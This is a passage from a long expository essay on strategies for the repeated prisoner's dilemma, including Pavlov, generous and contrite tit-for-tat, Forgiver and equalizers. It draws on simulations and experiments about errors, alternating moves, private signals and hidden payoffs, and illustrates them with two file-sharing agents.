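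Adding generous tit-for-tat made the model too complicated for a proof, so Imhof and colleagues computed the result for a population of 10,000. The table shows the share of time the population spent on each strategy when generous players forgave one defection in ten and c was 1. Tit-for-tat and constant cooperation together accounted for less than 1% of the time.

| b | Constant defection | Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/10 | Pavlov |
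|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36% | 63% | under 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 67% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 2% | 94% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Generous tit-for-tat therefore works in part of the range where Pavlov fails, but only if it forgives sparingly. At b = 1.5, the limit q ≤ 1 − c/b is one third. When the researchers set q to exactly that value, constant defection accounted for 95% of the time. At b = 2, the limit is one half, and setting q to that value resulted in constant defection 89% of the time.

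Baek and colleagues allowed many more rival strategies, fixing b at 1 and varying c. Among all 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise, Pavlov was the most common when c was below about 0.46, and constant defection was the most common above that. When payoffs strongly affected reproduction and c was low, the population played Pavlov almost all the time. When strategies could randomise, selection favoured a variant of Pavlov for c up to about 0.45. In a separate simulation where players could respond only to their partner's last move, selection favoured something like generous tit-for-tat only up to about 0.25. These two limits correspond to minimum b/c ratios of about 2.2 for the Pavlov variant and 4 for generous tit-for-tat.

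The two papers nearly agree on Pavlov's threshold, which is 2 in Imhof and colleagues' model with all four strategies and about 2.2 in Baek and colleagues'. They disagree about generous tit-for-tat, which did best at ratios of 2 and below in Imhof and colleagues' calculation. The choice of rivals probably explains the disagreement. Imhof and colleagues included one predefined generous strategy among five, whereas Baek and colleagues drew new strategies at random from a continuous range, most of which are far from a safe level of generosity. Pavlov's threshold is also easier to trust because it follows directly from the condition 2R ≥ T + P.

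### What changes when players take turns

Pavlov recovers from a mistake only if both players return to cooperation in the same round, so it fails to recover when they move in turn. Suppose agent A decides each morning whether to send its file, and agent B decides each evening, after seeing what A did. The table starts with A defecting by mistake after steady cooperation. It compares Pavlov with Forgiver, the memory-one strategy (1, 0, 1, 1), which answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again whatever the partner does.

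| Turn | Player | Two Pavlov players | Two Forgivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D (mistake) | D (mistake) |
| 2 | B | D | D |
| 3 | A | C | C |
| 4 | B | D | C |
| 5 | A | D | C |
| 6 | B | C | C |
| 7 | A | D | C |
| 8 | B | D | C |

Under Pavlov, A tries to restore cooperation on turn 3. B has just defected, and A's cooperation rewards that defection, so B defects again. The players then cooperate on only one turn in three until another mistake occurs. Two tit-for-tat players would do worse, defecting on every turn. Two Forgivers recover after a single retaliation, because a Forgiver that has defected still cooperates if its partner cooperated.

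Unlike Pavlov, Forgiver does poorly when both players move at once. After A's mistake, B retaliates while A cooperates, then A retaliates while B cooperates, and the cycle repeats as it does with tit-for-tat. A designer therefore has to know whether players move at once or take turns before choosing between Pavlov and Forgiver.

In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated payoffs for all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can play. For six of them, the table shows what the row strategy earns over a match against the column strategy, with b = 3, c = 1, a 5% error rate and 100 moves by each player. Grim cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

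| | Forgiver | Pavlov | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Constant cooperation | Constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forgiver** | 174.8 | 166.9 | 163.5 | −12.7 | 194.3 | −36.1 |
| **Pavlov** | 169.1 | 106.5 | 162.3 | −12.0 | 230.9 | −35.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 178.1 | 176.7 | 104.5 | 24.5 | 194.5 | 5.1 |
| **Grim** | 152.0 | 148.8 | 40.5 | 28.1 | 262.9 | 9.5 |
| **Constant cooperation** | 177.2 | 67.3 | 176.6 | −28.8 | 190.0 | −80.0 |
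| **Constant defection** | 148.4 | 144.9 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 280.0 | 10.0 |

Against copies of themselves, Forgiver earns 174.8, Pavlov 106.5 and tit-for-tat 104.5. Forgiver loses about as much to a constant defector as Pavlov does, since both cooperate every other round. Tit-for-tat and Pavlov earn far more from each other than from copies of themselves, because the mixed pair corrects its mistakes, unlike two copies of either strategy.

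Zagorsky and colleagues then simulated populations that started with random mixes of the 26 strategies. With b = 3, 77% of the populations settled on a cooperative mixture in which Forgiver made up 83% of players, 18% settled on Grim, and 5% on constant defection. With b = 2, the share of populations that settled on the Forgiver mixture fell to 33%, and the share that settled on Grim rose to 52%. Higher error rates also made the cooperative outcome much less likely.

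A population of Forgiver players can be invaded by other strategies. Against Forgiver, tit-for-tat earns 178.1 and constant cooperation earns 177.2, while Forgiver itself earns only 174.8. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, show how to remove that advantage. They identify every memory-one strategy that can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium when players take turns and make occasional mistakes. All of these strategies cooperate whenever the partner has just cooperated and randomise after mutual defection. One is generous tit-for-tat at its maximum safe q. Another is a version of Forgiver that cooperates after mutual defection only about 65% of the time when b = 3, c = 1 and the error rate is 2%.

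Even these strategies are less stable than Pavlov is when players move simultaneously. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population using it drives out any small group that uses another strategy. Pavlov is evolutionarily stable when moves are simultaneous, errors are rare and b > 2c. When players take turns, no cooperative memory-one strategy is evolutionarily stable, because constant cooperators or tit-for-tat players can drift in without earning less. Accordingly, in Park and colleagues' simulations with errors, cooperation was less common when players took turns, especially at intermediate benefits and error rates. Making the order of turns irregular reduced cooperation further.

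### Which rule people use

In *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wedekind and Milinski (1996) had people play both versions of the game, and cooperation dominated in both. About 70% of participants used a strategy like Pavlov and 30% used one like generous tit-for-tat, and they kept to the same type whether they moved simultaneously or in turn. As the theory predicts, the Pavlov-like players appeared to do better with simultaneous moves, and the players using generous tit-for-tat-like strategies earned more when taking turns.

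However, the Pavlov-like players lost less to defectors than the simple Pavlov rule would, and they were quicker to exploit cooperators. The 70% figure also depends on sorting every player into one of two types. In Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, the common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating, which neither type does. The experiment is weaker evidence that most people play Pavlov than that timing affects which rule earns more.

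### What "better" can mean

No strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable against all possible rivals if players never make mistakes and the game is long enough. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why cooperation keeps collapsing and returning. In a population of tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so a constant cooperator behaves like everyone else and earns the same. Constant cooperators can therefore become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, defectors can invade.

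Defection can collapse in a similar way. A player that defects first and then copies its partner behaves just like a constant defector as long as everyone defects. Once such players are common, a newcomer that cooperates for the first two rounds and then copies its partner can establish cooperation with them. García and van Veelen show that paths like these lead out of every equilibrium, however sophisticated the strategies are. Their simulations, which put no limit on the strategies' complexity, cycled between cooperation and defection.

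Mistakes weaken this result because they occasionally create situations that would otherwise never arise, and strategies that look identical without mistakes then earn different amounts. Pavlov can therefore be evolutionarily stable in the noisy simultaneous game. But Park and colleagues point out that even a stable strategy eventually disappears from a finite population, because a less successful rival sometimes takes over by chance.

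In these models, a strategy does better if the population uses it more of the time, which depends partly on how new strategies arise. García and van Veelen argue that how they arise affects the level of cooperation more than how clever the strategies are. Baek and colleagues found support for this in a test where most new strategies had cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1 and only one move in 10,000 went wrong. Under those conditions, cooperation at intermediate costs could increase greatly. In a tournament, "better" means a higher score against a particular field, and Rapoport and colleagues show that which strategy scores higher also depends on the tournament's design and the payoffs.

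A designer choosing a rule for one agent does not need it to survive generations of mutants. With simultaneous moves, b = 3 and c = 1, Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 earn the same with copies of themselves, and both make cooperation the better choice for the partner. Generous tit-for-tat loses less to a constant defector and treats a constant cooperator much better. At a 1% error rate, generous tit-for-tat and a constant cooperator earn a total of 3.95 a round, whereas Pavlov and a constant cooperator earn 2.98, most of which goes to Pavlov. Exploiting cooperators protects a Pavlov population from invasion, but it is a drawback in an agent meant to serve joint welfare. Pavlov's main practical advantage is that it has no q to set, but it recovers quickly from errors only if both players have seen the same moves.

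## What if the two players see different things?

After a perception error, such as A's spam filter deleting B's file, the two players' records differ and neither player knows it. Some strategies are good at repairing visible mistakes but fail completely in this situation.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

When two tit-for-tat players fall into a feud after an accident, each treats the other's retaliation as a new offence. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids this by keeping track of who is at fault. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) sets out the rules. A player is in good standing after it cooperates and in bad standing after it defects, unless the defection was justified because the player was in good standing and its partner was not. Contrite tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then defects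 only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

The table shows how two such players recover when a server fault blocks A's file in round 2, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Round | A | B | Standing afterwards (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | good, good | 2, 2 | Both cooperate |
| 2 | D | C | bad, good | 3, −1 | A defects by mistake |
| 3 | C | D | good, good | −1, 3 | A is at fault and cooperates, and B's defection is justified |
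| 4 | C | C | good, good | 2, 2 | Both are in good standing |

The repair takes two rounds, as with Pavlov, but is fairer. Over rounds 2 and 3, each contrite player earns 2 in total. With Pavlov, the player that made the mistake earns 3 over the same two rounds and the other loses 1.

Contrite tit-for-tat also loses only one round to a constant defector, and Sugden showed that it is evolutionarily stable when implementation errors are rare. Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations that started with constant defectors and added random new strategies. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation to defect was high, in 71 of 100 when it was low, and in every run when players took turns. In the alternating game, no cooperative memory-one strategy that uses only moves is evolutionarily stable, so standing adds information that the last moves don't contain.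 A longer record of moves can't fully replace standing either. If two players have been defecting in turn, only the one that started is in bad standing, and the first defection may be older than the record.

### One misread move starts a feud

Standing works only if the players agree on it. In the next table, both players cooperate in round 2, but A misreads B's move as a defection.

| Round | A | B | According to A | According to B |
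|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | D | C | A's defection was justified | A defected without cause |
| 4 | C | D | B defected without cause | B's defection was justified |
| 5 | D | C | A's defection was justified | A defected without cause |

The pattern then repeats until another error breaks it. Each player earns an average of 1 a round, the same as in a feud between two ordinary tit-for-tat players. A contrite player accepts punishment only when its own record shows that it is at fault, and here each player's record shows that the other is at fault.

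Pavlov recovers from the same misreading. In round 3, A defects because the moves seemed to differ, while B cooperates. Both players see that round correctly, so they make Pavlov's usual repair by defecting together once and then cooperating. Pavlov's choice depends only on whether the players' last moves matched, not on who was to blame, so the two players choose the same move once both have read one round correctly.

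Boerlijst and colleagues also introduced two new strategies. Remorse cooperates if it was in bad standing after the last round or if both players cooperated in that round. Prudent Pavlov behaves like Pavlov but returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It counts those rounds by giving each of its own defections one of two labels. It doesn't track its partner's standing, so the two players can't disagree about who is in good standing.

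The table shows what happens after a single error when each strategy plays against a copy of itself. The last column gives the condition for evolutionary stability in a long donation game with rare implementation errors.

| Strategy | After an implementation error | After a perception error | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Recovers after 2 rounds | Feud, each earns 1 a round | b > c |
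| Remorse | Recovers after 3 rounds | Feud, each earns 0.5 a round | b < 2c |
| Pavlov | Recovers after 2 rounds | Recovers after 2 disturbed rounds | b > 2c |
| Prudent Pavlov | Recovers after 3 rounds | Recovers after 3 disturbed rounds | b > 1.5c |

Prudent Pavlov can sustain cooperation at a smaller benefit than Pavlov because it punishes for longer. A player that defects once gets T and then P twice, instead of R three times, so defecting lowers its total payoff if 3R > T + 2P, or b > 1.5c in the donation game. Prudent Pavlov also cooperates with a constant defector only every third round, while Pavlov does so every other round. But each accident leads to five defections instead of three. At a 1% implementation error rate, two copies cooperate in roughly 95% of moves, compared with 97% for Pavlov.

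The evidence for Prudent Pavlov is weaker than for the older strategies. The stability condition assumes errors in implementation, and the paper traces the effects of only a single misread move. If misreadings are common, a second may occur before the players have recovered from the first.

### Public and private signals

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, where firms agree to keep prices high and each could profit by secretly breaking the agreement. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed firms that see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand was weak. In their solution, every firm produces more for a fixed time whenever the price falls below a set level, then returns to the agreement. The firms may be fairly sure that nobody cheated, but they punish anyway because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

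This works because the price is public, so each firm knows when the others are punishing and is willing to join in. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin generalized this result by extending the folk theorem to games with imperfect public signals. They showed that patient players can sustain cooperation if the signals are informative enough about who did what.

Private signals remove this common starting point. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) gives the example of George Stigler's 1964 model of secret price cuts, in which neither prices nor sales are public. A firm that loses customers can't tell whether a rival has undercut it, and the rival doesn't know that the firm has lost customers. Pricing algorithms can face the same problem.

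In the file-sharing example, suppose the plan is for both agents to cooperate until they see a bad signal, and A then gets one. If A trusts that B is following the plan, the signal must be a false alarm. B doesn't know about it and is about to cooperate again. If the two agents' signals are independent, A also can't infer anything from its bad signal about what B has seen. A therefore expects the same behaviour from B as after a good signal, so A's best move is also the same. But if A doesn't punish after bad signals, B can defect freely.

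Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, cites Hitoshi Matsushima's 1991 formal version of this argument. Constant defection is the only equilibrium if signals are independent, players don't randomise, and they ignore past information that is irrelevant to payoffs. One way to avoid this result is to make a player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that it is willing to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one.

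### A strategy that fixes the partner's payoff

An equalizer strategy creates this indifference by giving the partner the same long-run payoff whatever the partner does. Boerlijst and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, a memory-one equalizer exists for every target payoff π between P and R. It adjusts the chance of cooperating to whether the partner has just earned more or less than the target:

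chance of cooperating next = (1 after cooperating, 0 after defecting) + a(π − partner's last payoff).

Here a is a positive number small enough to keep all four results between 0 and 1. Setting b = 3, c = 1, the target π = 2, and a = 1/3 gives the following rule.

| Last round (equalizer, partner) | Starting value | Partner's payoff | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 2 | 1 |
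| CD | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| DC | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

This is generous tit-for-tat with q = 2/3, the most forgiveness that is safe for these payoffs. Lowering the target to π = 1 with the same a makes the player less cooperative. It then cooperates with probability 2/3 after cooperation and 1/3 after defection, and every partner averages a payoff of 1 per round.

The proof has four steps:

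1. Let x₁ be the chance that the equalizer player cooperates in round 1, x₂ the chance in round 2, and so on. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the partner's expected payoffs in those rounds.
2. Averaging the rule over all four outcomes gives xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + a(π − Aₙ). Rearranged, Aₙ − π = (xₙ − xₙ₊₁)/a.
3. Add this up over N rounds. On the right, x₂ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, as does every other term except the first and last. Dividing by N shows that the partner's average payoff differs from π by (x₁ − xₙ₊₁)/(aN), where the final x belongs to the round after the last one counted.
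4. Both remaining terms are probabilities, so their difference is never more than 1. The gap between the partner's average and π is therefore at most 1/(aN), which shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

None of the steps uses the partner's strategy, so the result holds even against a partner that has unlimited memory or knows the rule. The equalizer player cooperates less after its partner earns more than the target, and more after its partner earns less.

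Some strategies can still force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs when each player sees the other's move only through a private good or bad signal that may be wrong. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, find that only two kinds of memory-one strategy can do this, with or without errors. These are zero-determinant strategies, which include equalizers, and strategies that ignore the past.

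### Why indifferent players don't need beliefs

If A plays an equalizer, B doesn't have to guess what A has seen. A bad signal on A's side lowers the payoff B can expect in the next round, but cooperating and defecting are equally good for B whichever signal A received. B is therefore willing to play an equalizer itself, which makes A indifferent too. Neither player gains by changing its strategy, so the pair is in equilibrium.

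*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) uses strategies of this kind to show that patient players with accurate enough private signals can reach any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Piccione (2002) obtained a similar result.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the other player has privately observed. Heller explains that a player in such an equilibrium would have no reason to change its plan even if it secretly learned its partner's entire history. Player A therefore doesn't have to estimate what B has seen, what B thinks A has seen, and so on after every round, which would otherwise be very difficult. The strategies can also be simple enough for a machine with two internal states. But the prisoner's dilemma appears to be a favourable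 case. Ely and colleagues find that in most other games, belief-free equilibria can't produce every payoff that the folk theorem would allow, even when the signals become almost perfect.

### How accurate do the signals have to be?

For the donation game, we can calculate how strongly an agent must respond to its signals. Suppose each player's signal about the other's last move is correct with probability p > 1/2. Each player is more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one, and the gap is the difference between these two probabilities. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If payoffs keep their value but the game may end, δ is the chance of another round.

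Consider B's choice in a single round:

- Cooperating costs B c now.
- It raises the chance that A gets a good signal from 1 − p to p, an increase of 2p − 1.
- A's chance of cooperating in the next round therefore rises by (2p − 1) × gap.
- That cooperation is worth b to B, discounted by δ.

B is indifferent when c = δb(2p − 1) × gap, so

gap = c / (δb(2p − 1)).

*Behavioral Approach to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, 2013) proves that two players using the same rule of this type are in equilibrium only if the gap has exactly this size. Each player would rather always defect if the gap is smaller, and always cooperate if it is larger. A player who always cooperates does not carry out the punishments that the rule requires after bad signals.

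The formula also determines how well the rule does with a copy of itself. Suppose players always cooperate after a good signal, and let s be the long-run share of rounds in which each player cooperates. A player gets a bad signal with probability (1 − p)s + p(1 − s) and then defects with probability equal to the gap. This gives s = (1 − p × gap)/(1 − (2p − 1) × gap). The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and δ close to 1.

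| Signal accuracy p | Required gap | Chance of cooperating after a bad signal | Cooperation rate with a copy | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Less accurate signals reduce cooperation because they produce more false alarms and because players must punish each alarm more severely, since a defector is more likely to escape notice. At p = 2/3, the rule becomes plain tit-for-tat, which cooperates half the time.

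When p is below two thirds, the required gap exceeds 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so no rule that reacts only to the latest signal can make cooperation worthwhile. In general, p must be at least 1/2 + c/(2δb). When δ is close to 1, signals must be right at least about 55% of the time if b is ten times c, and about 83% of the time if b is only 1.5 times c.

An agent with poorer signals has to combine evidence from many rounds. At p = 0.6, a partner that always cooperates produces about 60 good signals in 100 rounds, and one that always defects produces about 40. One signal is weak evidence, but the total distinguishes the two partners fairly well. Ely and colleagues describe how Matsushima added such multi-round review phases to Ely and Välimäki's strategies and proved the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals that are only slightly informative.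 Agents that use this approach respond slowly to their partners, so it suits only very patient players.

### Indifference gives no reason to cooperate

An equalizer's weakness follows from its definition. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that two players using equalizers have no reason either to keep their strategies or to switch. If both switch, they will probably end up out of equilibrium.

Two agents that follow the rule for p = 0.9 in the table above each earn 1.875 a round. A constant defector also earns 1.875 a round against a rule-follower, while the rule-follower loses 0.625. Two constant defectors each earn 0. Defectors therefore do as well as rule-followers against a rule-follower and better against a defector. This gives them an advantage in any mixed population, and they can spread until nobody cooperates.

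Heller proves that this problem is general. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only belief-free equilibria that pass even a weak test of stability are those in which everyone always defects. In the others, players who defect whenever defecting is one of the optimal actions can take over, and constant defectors can then replace them. In most published constructions, constant defectors can take over directly. A learning agent could drift in the same way, since its rewards give it no reason to prefer cooperation.

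However, Heller cites a 2013 result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Other equilibria may depend on details of the signals that no designer could know precisely. Together, the two results suggest that constant defection is the only outcome that withstands both kinds of disturbance. Heller leaves open whether a new mechanism could make cooperation stable when private signals are independent.

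Communication can help players coordinate punishments again. Heller discusses equilibria in which players publicly report their private signals. They strictly prefer to follow the plan when choosing their moves and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully. These equilibria pass the weak stability test. Strongly correlated signals can also support stable cooperation, because each player then has a good idea of what the other has seen. The file-sharing agents could communicate by comparing delivery logs, provided that neither can profit from a false entry.

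A designer who controls one agent's rule can also make the gap somewhat larger than the formula requires. At p = 0.9, for example, the agent could cooperate only half the time after a bad signal, which makes the gap 0.5 instead of 0.42. A partner then earns 1.85 a round by always cooperating and 1.65 by always defecting, so it has a positive reason to cooperate. Two copies of the agent still cooperate in about 92% of rounds, compared with 94% before. This is no longer an equilibrium, because the agent would earn slightly more by never punishing, so it works only if learning does not change the agent's rule.

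### People retaliate more when signals are better

The formula predicts that people will punish bad signals more severely when the signals are less reliable. Matsushima and colleagues tested this at the University of Tokyo in 2006. A player who cooperated lost 10 points and gave the partner 55, and after each round there was a 29 in 30 chance of another. Participants saw only a private signal of the partner's move, which was correct 90% of the time in some games and 60% in others. Everyone played both versions, and the researchers varied which came first.

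*Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) repeated the test with the same payoffs and 224 new participants. This time the signals were 90% or 70% accurate, and each person played only one version. The table compares the predicted and observed differences in cooperation after good versus bad signals.

| Experiment | Signal accuracy | Predicted gap | Observed gap | Overall cooperation |
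|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsushima and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.235 | 0.508 | 67.2% |
| Matsushima and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.165 | 35.5% |
| Kayaba and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.235 | 0.365 | 84.5% |
| Kayaba and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.289 | 59.8% |

In the first experiment, people retaliated about three times as strongly when signals were accurate, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the second, retaliation was only slightly stronger with accurate signals, and the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level when the researchers averaged each person's behaviour first. In both experiments, retaliation did not increase when signals got worse, and it was far too weak to deter defection when they were poor.

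In the first experiment, spending 10 points on cooperation brought back an average of about 22 points in the next round through the partner's response when signals were 90% accurate, but less than 2 when they were 60% accurate. In the second experiment, the returns were about 16 and 6. A selfish player would therefore have done well to cooperate when signals were accurate and defect when they were not, and the cooperation rates differed in the same direction.

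Matsushima and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people sometimes choose at random, feel guilty about defecting after a good signal, and resent cooperating after a bad one. The strength of each motive may vary with signal accuracy. The model can reproduce any pattern of the general kind they observed, so its good fit is weak evidence that these motives are the cause. A simpler possibility is that people give a partner the benefit of the doubt when a bad signal might well be false. Participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment also excused a first defection more often when moves could go wrong than when they couldn't.

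The two groups disagree about how people forgive. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that 60% to 80% of their participants used some form of generous tit-for-tat, forgiving at random, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues found that most cooperative players waited for a second or third defection before retaliating. Part of the difference may arise because Kayaba and colleagues included many more random strategies in their analysis. The games also differed, since Fudenberg's participants saw each other's actual moves and could count defections reliably.

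## What is lost when an agent cannot see what others earn?

Suppose the file-sharing agents stop misreading each other's moves by keeping a shared delivery log. Each knows which files the other sent, but not how much the other values a file or gives up to send one. Tit-for-tat and Pavlov don't use these values while they run, but a designer may need them to choose a rule or set it up.

### What each rule needs to know

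| Rule | What the agent observes each round | What the designer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The partner's move | Which action counts as defection |
| Generous tit-for-tat | The partner's move | The same, plus the partner's costs and benefits, to set q |
| Equalizer | Both players' moves | The partner's payoff in each of the four outcomes |
| Pavlov | Its own move and payoff | Which payoffs count as good |

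Tit-for-tat does not use payoffs, but whether an action is a defection depends on them. Withholding a file is a defection only if sending it would raise the receiver's payoff by more than it would lower the sender's. If sending a file today would lower B's payoff by 4 and raise A's by 3, their joint payoff would fall by 1, so B serves joint welfare by keeping the file. A cannot see B's payoff, so it treats the missing file as a defection and retaliates.

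Pavlov needs neither the label nor the log, but it has to remember what it did and how that turned out. According to *The Pavlov Strategy*, an essay on LessWrong, people are more likely to use generous tit-for-tat than Pavlov when they have to play a memory game at the same time, so Pavlov probably takes more working memory.

### Setting forgiveness without the partner's payoffs

In the limit q ≤ 1 − c/b, c is the payoff the partner gives up by cooperating, and b is the payoff the partner gains when the agent cooperates. The standard donation game gives both players the same b and c, so an agent can work out the limit from its own payoffs. If the players' payoffs differ, its own payoffs give it no information about the limit.

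For example, if A's own b is 3c, A may assume that B's is too and set q = 0.6. But if B's b is only 2c, the safe limit for q is 0.5, so B gains by defecting against A.

A designer can guard against this by choosing q for the least favourable partner they expect, but this reduces cooperation more when errors are common. In a long game, two agents that use the largest safe q cooperate in a fraction 1 − ε/(1 − c/b) of rounds, where ε is the error rate. Setting q for b = 1.5c instead of b = 3c lowers this fraction from 98.5% to 97% at a 1% error rate, and from 85% to 70% at a 10% error rate.

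A could also search for the limit by raising q slowly until B starts to defect. This works if B does whatever earns it the most at the current q, but if B looks further ahead, it can cooperate until q is high and then start defecting.

### Fair shares and partners that can't help

Hidden payoffs also make it hard to say what each agent owes the other. Suppose each file is worth 3 to its receiver, but sending one costs 1 for A and 2 for B. If A sends a file every day, how often should B send one?

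| Standard | B sends a file | A earns per day | B earns per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of files | Every day | 2 | 1 |
| Largest total payoff | Every day | 2 | 1 |
| Nash bargaining | 11 days in 12 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Equal earnings | 4 days in 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains over what each would get without a deal, which is zero here. *Learning Equilibria of a Stochastic Game on Gaussian Interference Channels* (2015), which studies wireless users who interfere with one another, offers it as an alternative because maximising the total can be unfair to some users.

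Tit-for-tat enforces equal numbers of files. If B skips one day in five, A does too, and B's earnings fall to 0.8 a day, less than it gets by always sending. The log would look the same whether B was trying to equalise earnings or taking advantage of A, so A may have punished B for being fair. B could explain that its files are expensive, but it would have a reason to exaggerate the cost, and A couldn't check.

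A also can't tell from the log whether a partner is unwilling or unable to help. If B's data source fails for 30 days, the log shows 30 defections. If A plays generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, it withholds about 20 files in response. With b = 3 and c = 1, each withheld file lowers the joint payoff by 2, so the punishment lowers it by about 40 points without bringing B's files back any sooner. But if A excuses every claimed outage, B can invent outages. A reliable report on whether B's source is working would help more here than a better choice of q.

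### Can Pavlov do without this information?

Pavlov seems like a natural choice for an agent that cannot see what others earn, because it uses only the agent's own payoffs. It also doesn't need an agreed definition of cooperation, which is hard to write down in most games.

Whether the partner gains by defecting still depends on the partner's payoffs. When errors are rare, Pavlov deters defection only if the partner's b is at least 2c, compared with 1.5c for generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. Pavlov does not require the designer to choose q, but its fixed amount of forgiveness can also be wrong for a given partner.

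The designer must also decide which payoffs count as good. The table shows what happens when two copies of the rule use the same threshold in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors. The possible payoffs are −1, 0, 2 and 3.

| Threshold | What the rule does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Always repeats its last move, even a mistaken one | 1 |
| Between −1 and 0 | Accepts mutual defection, so one mistake ends cooperation | About 0 |
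| Between 0 and 2 | Plays Pavlov | About 2 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Accepts only exploiting its partner, so the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 1 |
| Above 3 | Changes its move every round | 1 |

The safe range is wide here, and an agent that knows its own payoffs can find it. When there are many possible actions, the best payoff an agent can reasonably expect depends on what its partner will accept. The designer then needs some standard of fairness, which again requires knowing the partner's payoffs.

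Payoffs can also be too noisy to reveal what the partner did. Suppose A's gain from its forecasts includes a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero. B's file raises that gain by 3, so A concludes that B sent the file if the gain is above 1.5. The table shows how often A is wrong, and how often two Pavlov players cooperate if both judge this way and make no other errors.

| Standard deviation of luck | Misread rounds | Cooperation rate |
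|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 66% |
| 3 | 31% | 53% |

A constant defector earns 1.5 a round against Pavlov. Once about one round in ten is misleading, two Pavlov players each earn less than 1.5 a round, so defecting against Pavlov becomes more profitable than playing Pavlov.

Averaging rewards over several rounds reduces the noise. If both agents keep the same move for nine rounds and then judge the average, a standard deviation of 3 in each reward falls to 1 in the average. But an agent can then defect for nine rounds before its partner responds, and every mistake takes nine times as long to repair.

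### Thresholds that adjust to experience

An agent that doesn't know what payoff to expect can learn an aspiration level, the payoff it hopes for. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998), each of two players changes its action only if its last payoff fell short of its aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The players update their aspirations based on the payoffs they receive, and the aspirations occasionally shift at random.

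Karandikar and colleagues prove that both players eventually cooperate most of the time if aspirations change slowly enough and random shifts are rare enough. The file-sharing example suggests why slow change helps. After a long spell of cooperation, both agents aspire to about 2. If one defects and the other responds by defecting, both soon earn 0. Their aspirations are still close to 2, so they keep changing their moves until they cooperate again. If aspirations fell quickly, both agents would soon accept 0 and keep defecting.

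An adjustable aspiration level also fixes one of Pavlov's weaknesses, which is that it keeps cooperating every other round against a constant defector. Against the same opponent, an agent with an adjustable level earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so its aspiration eventually falls below 0 and it defects from then on.

However, a partner can deliberately lower the agent's aspiration. Suppose A judges its results by the week, and B withholds its files until A's aspiration is close to 0. B then sends a file every other day. If A sends one every day, B averages 2.5 and A averages 0.5, which now seems good to A even though it is a quarter of what mutual cooperation would give it.

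Aspirations support less cooperation when partners keep changing. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) modelled a large population whose members meet new partners every round and share one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the average payoff. If agents responded strongly enough to disappointment, some cooperated in the long run, but always fewer than half.

### What uncoupled learning rules can't guarantee

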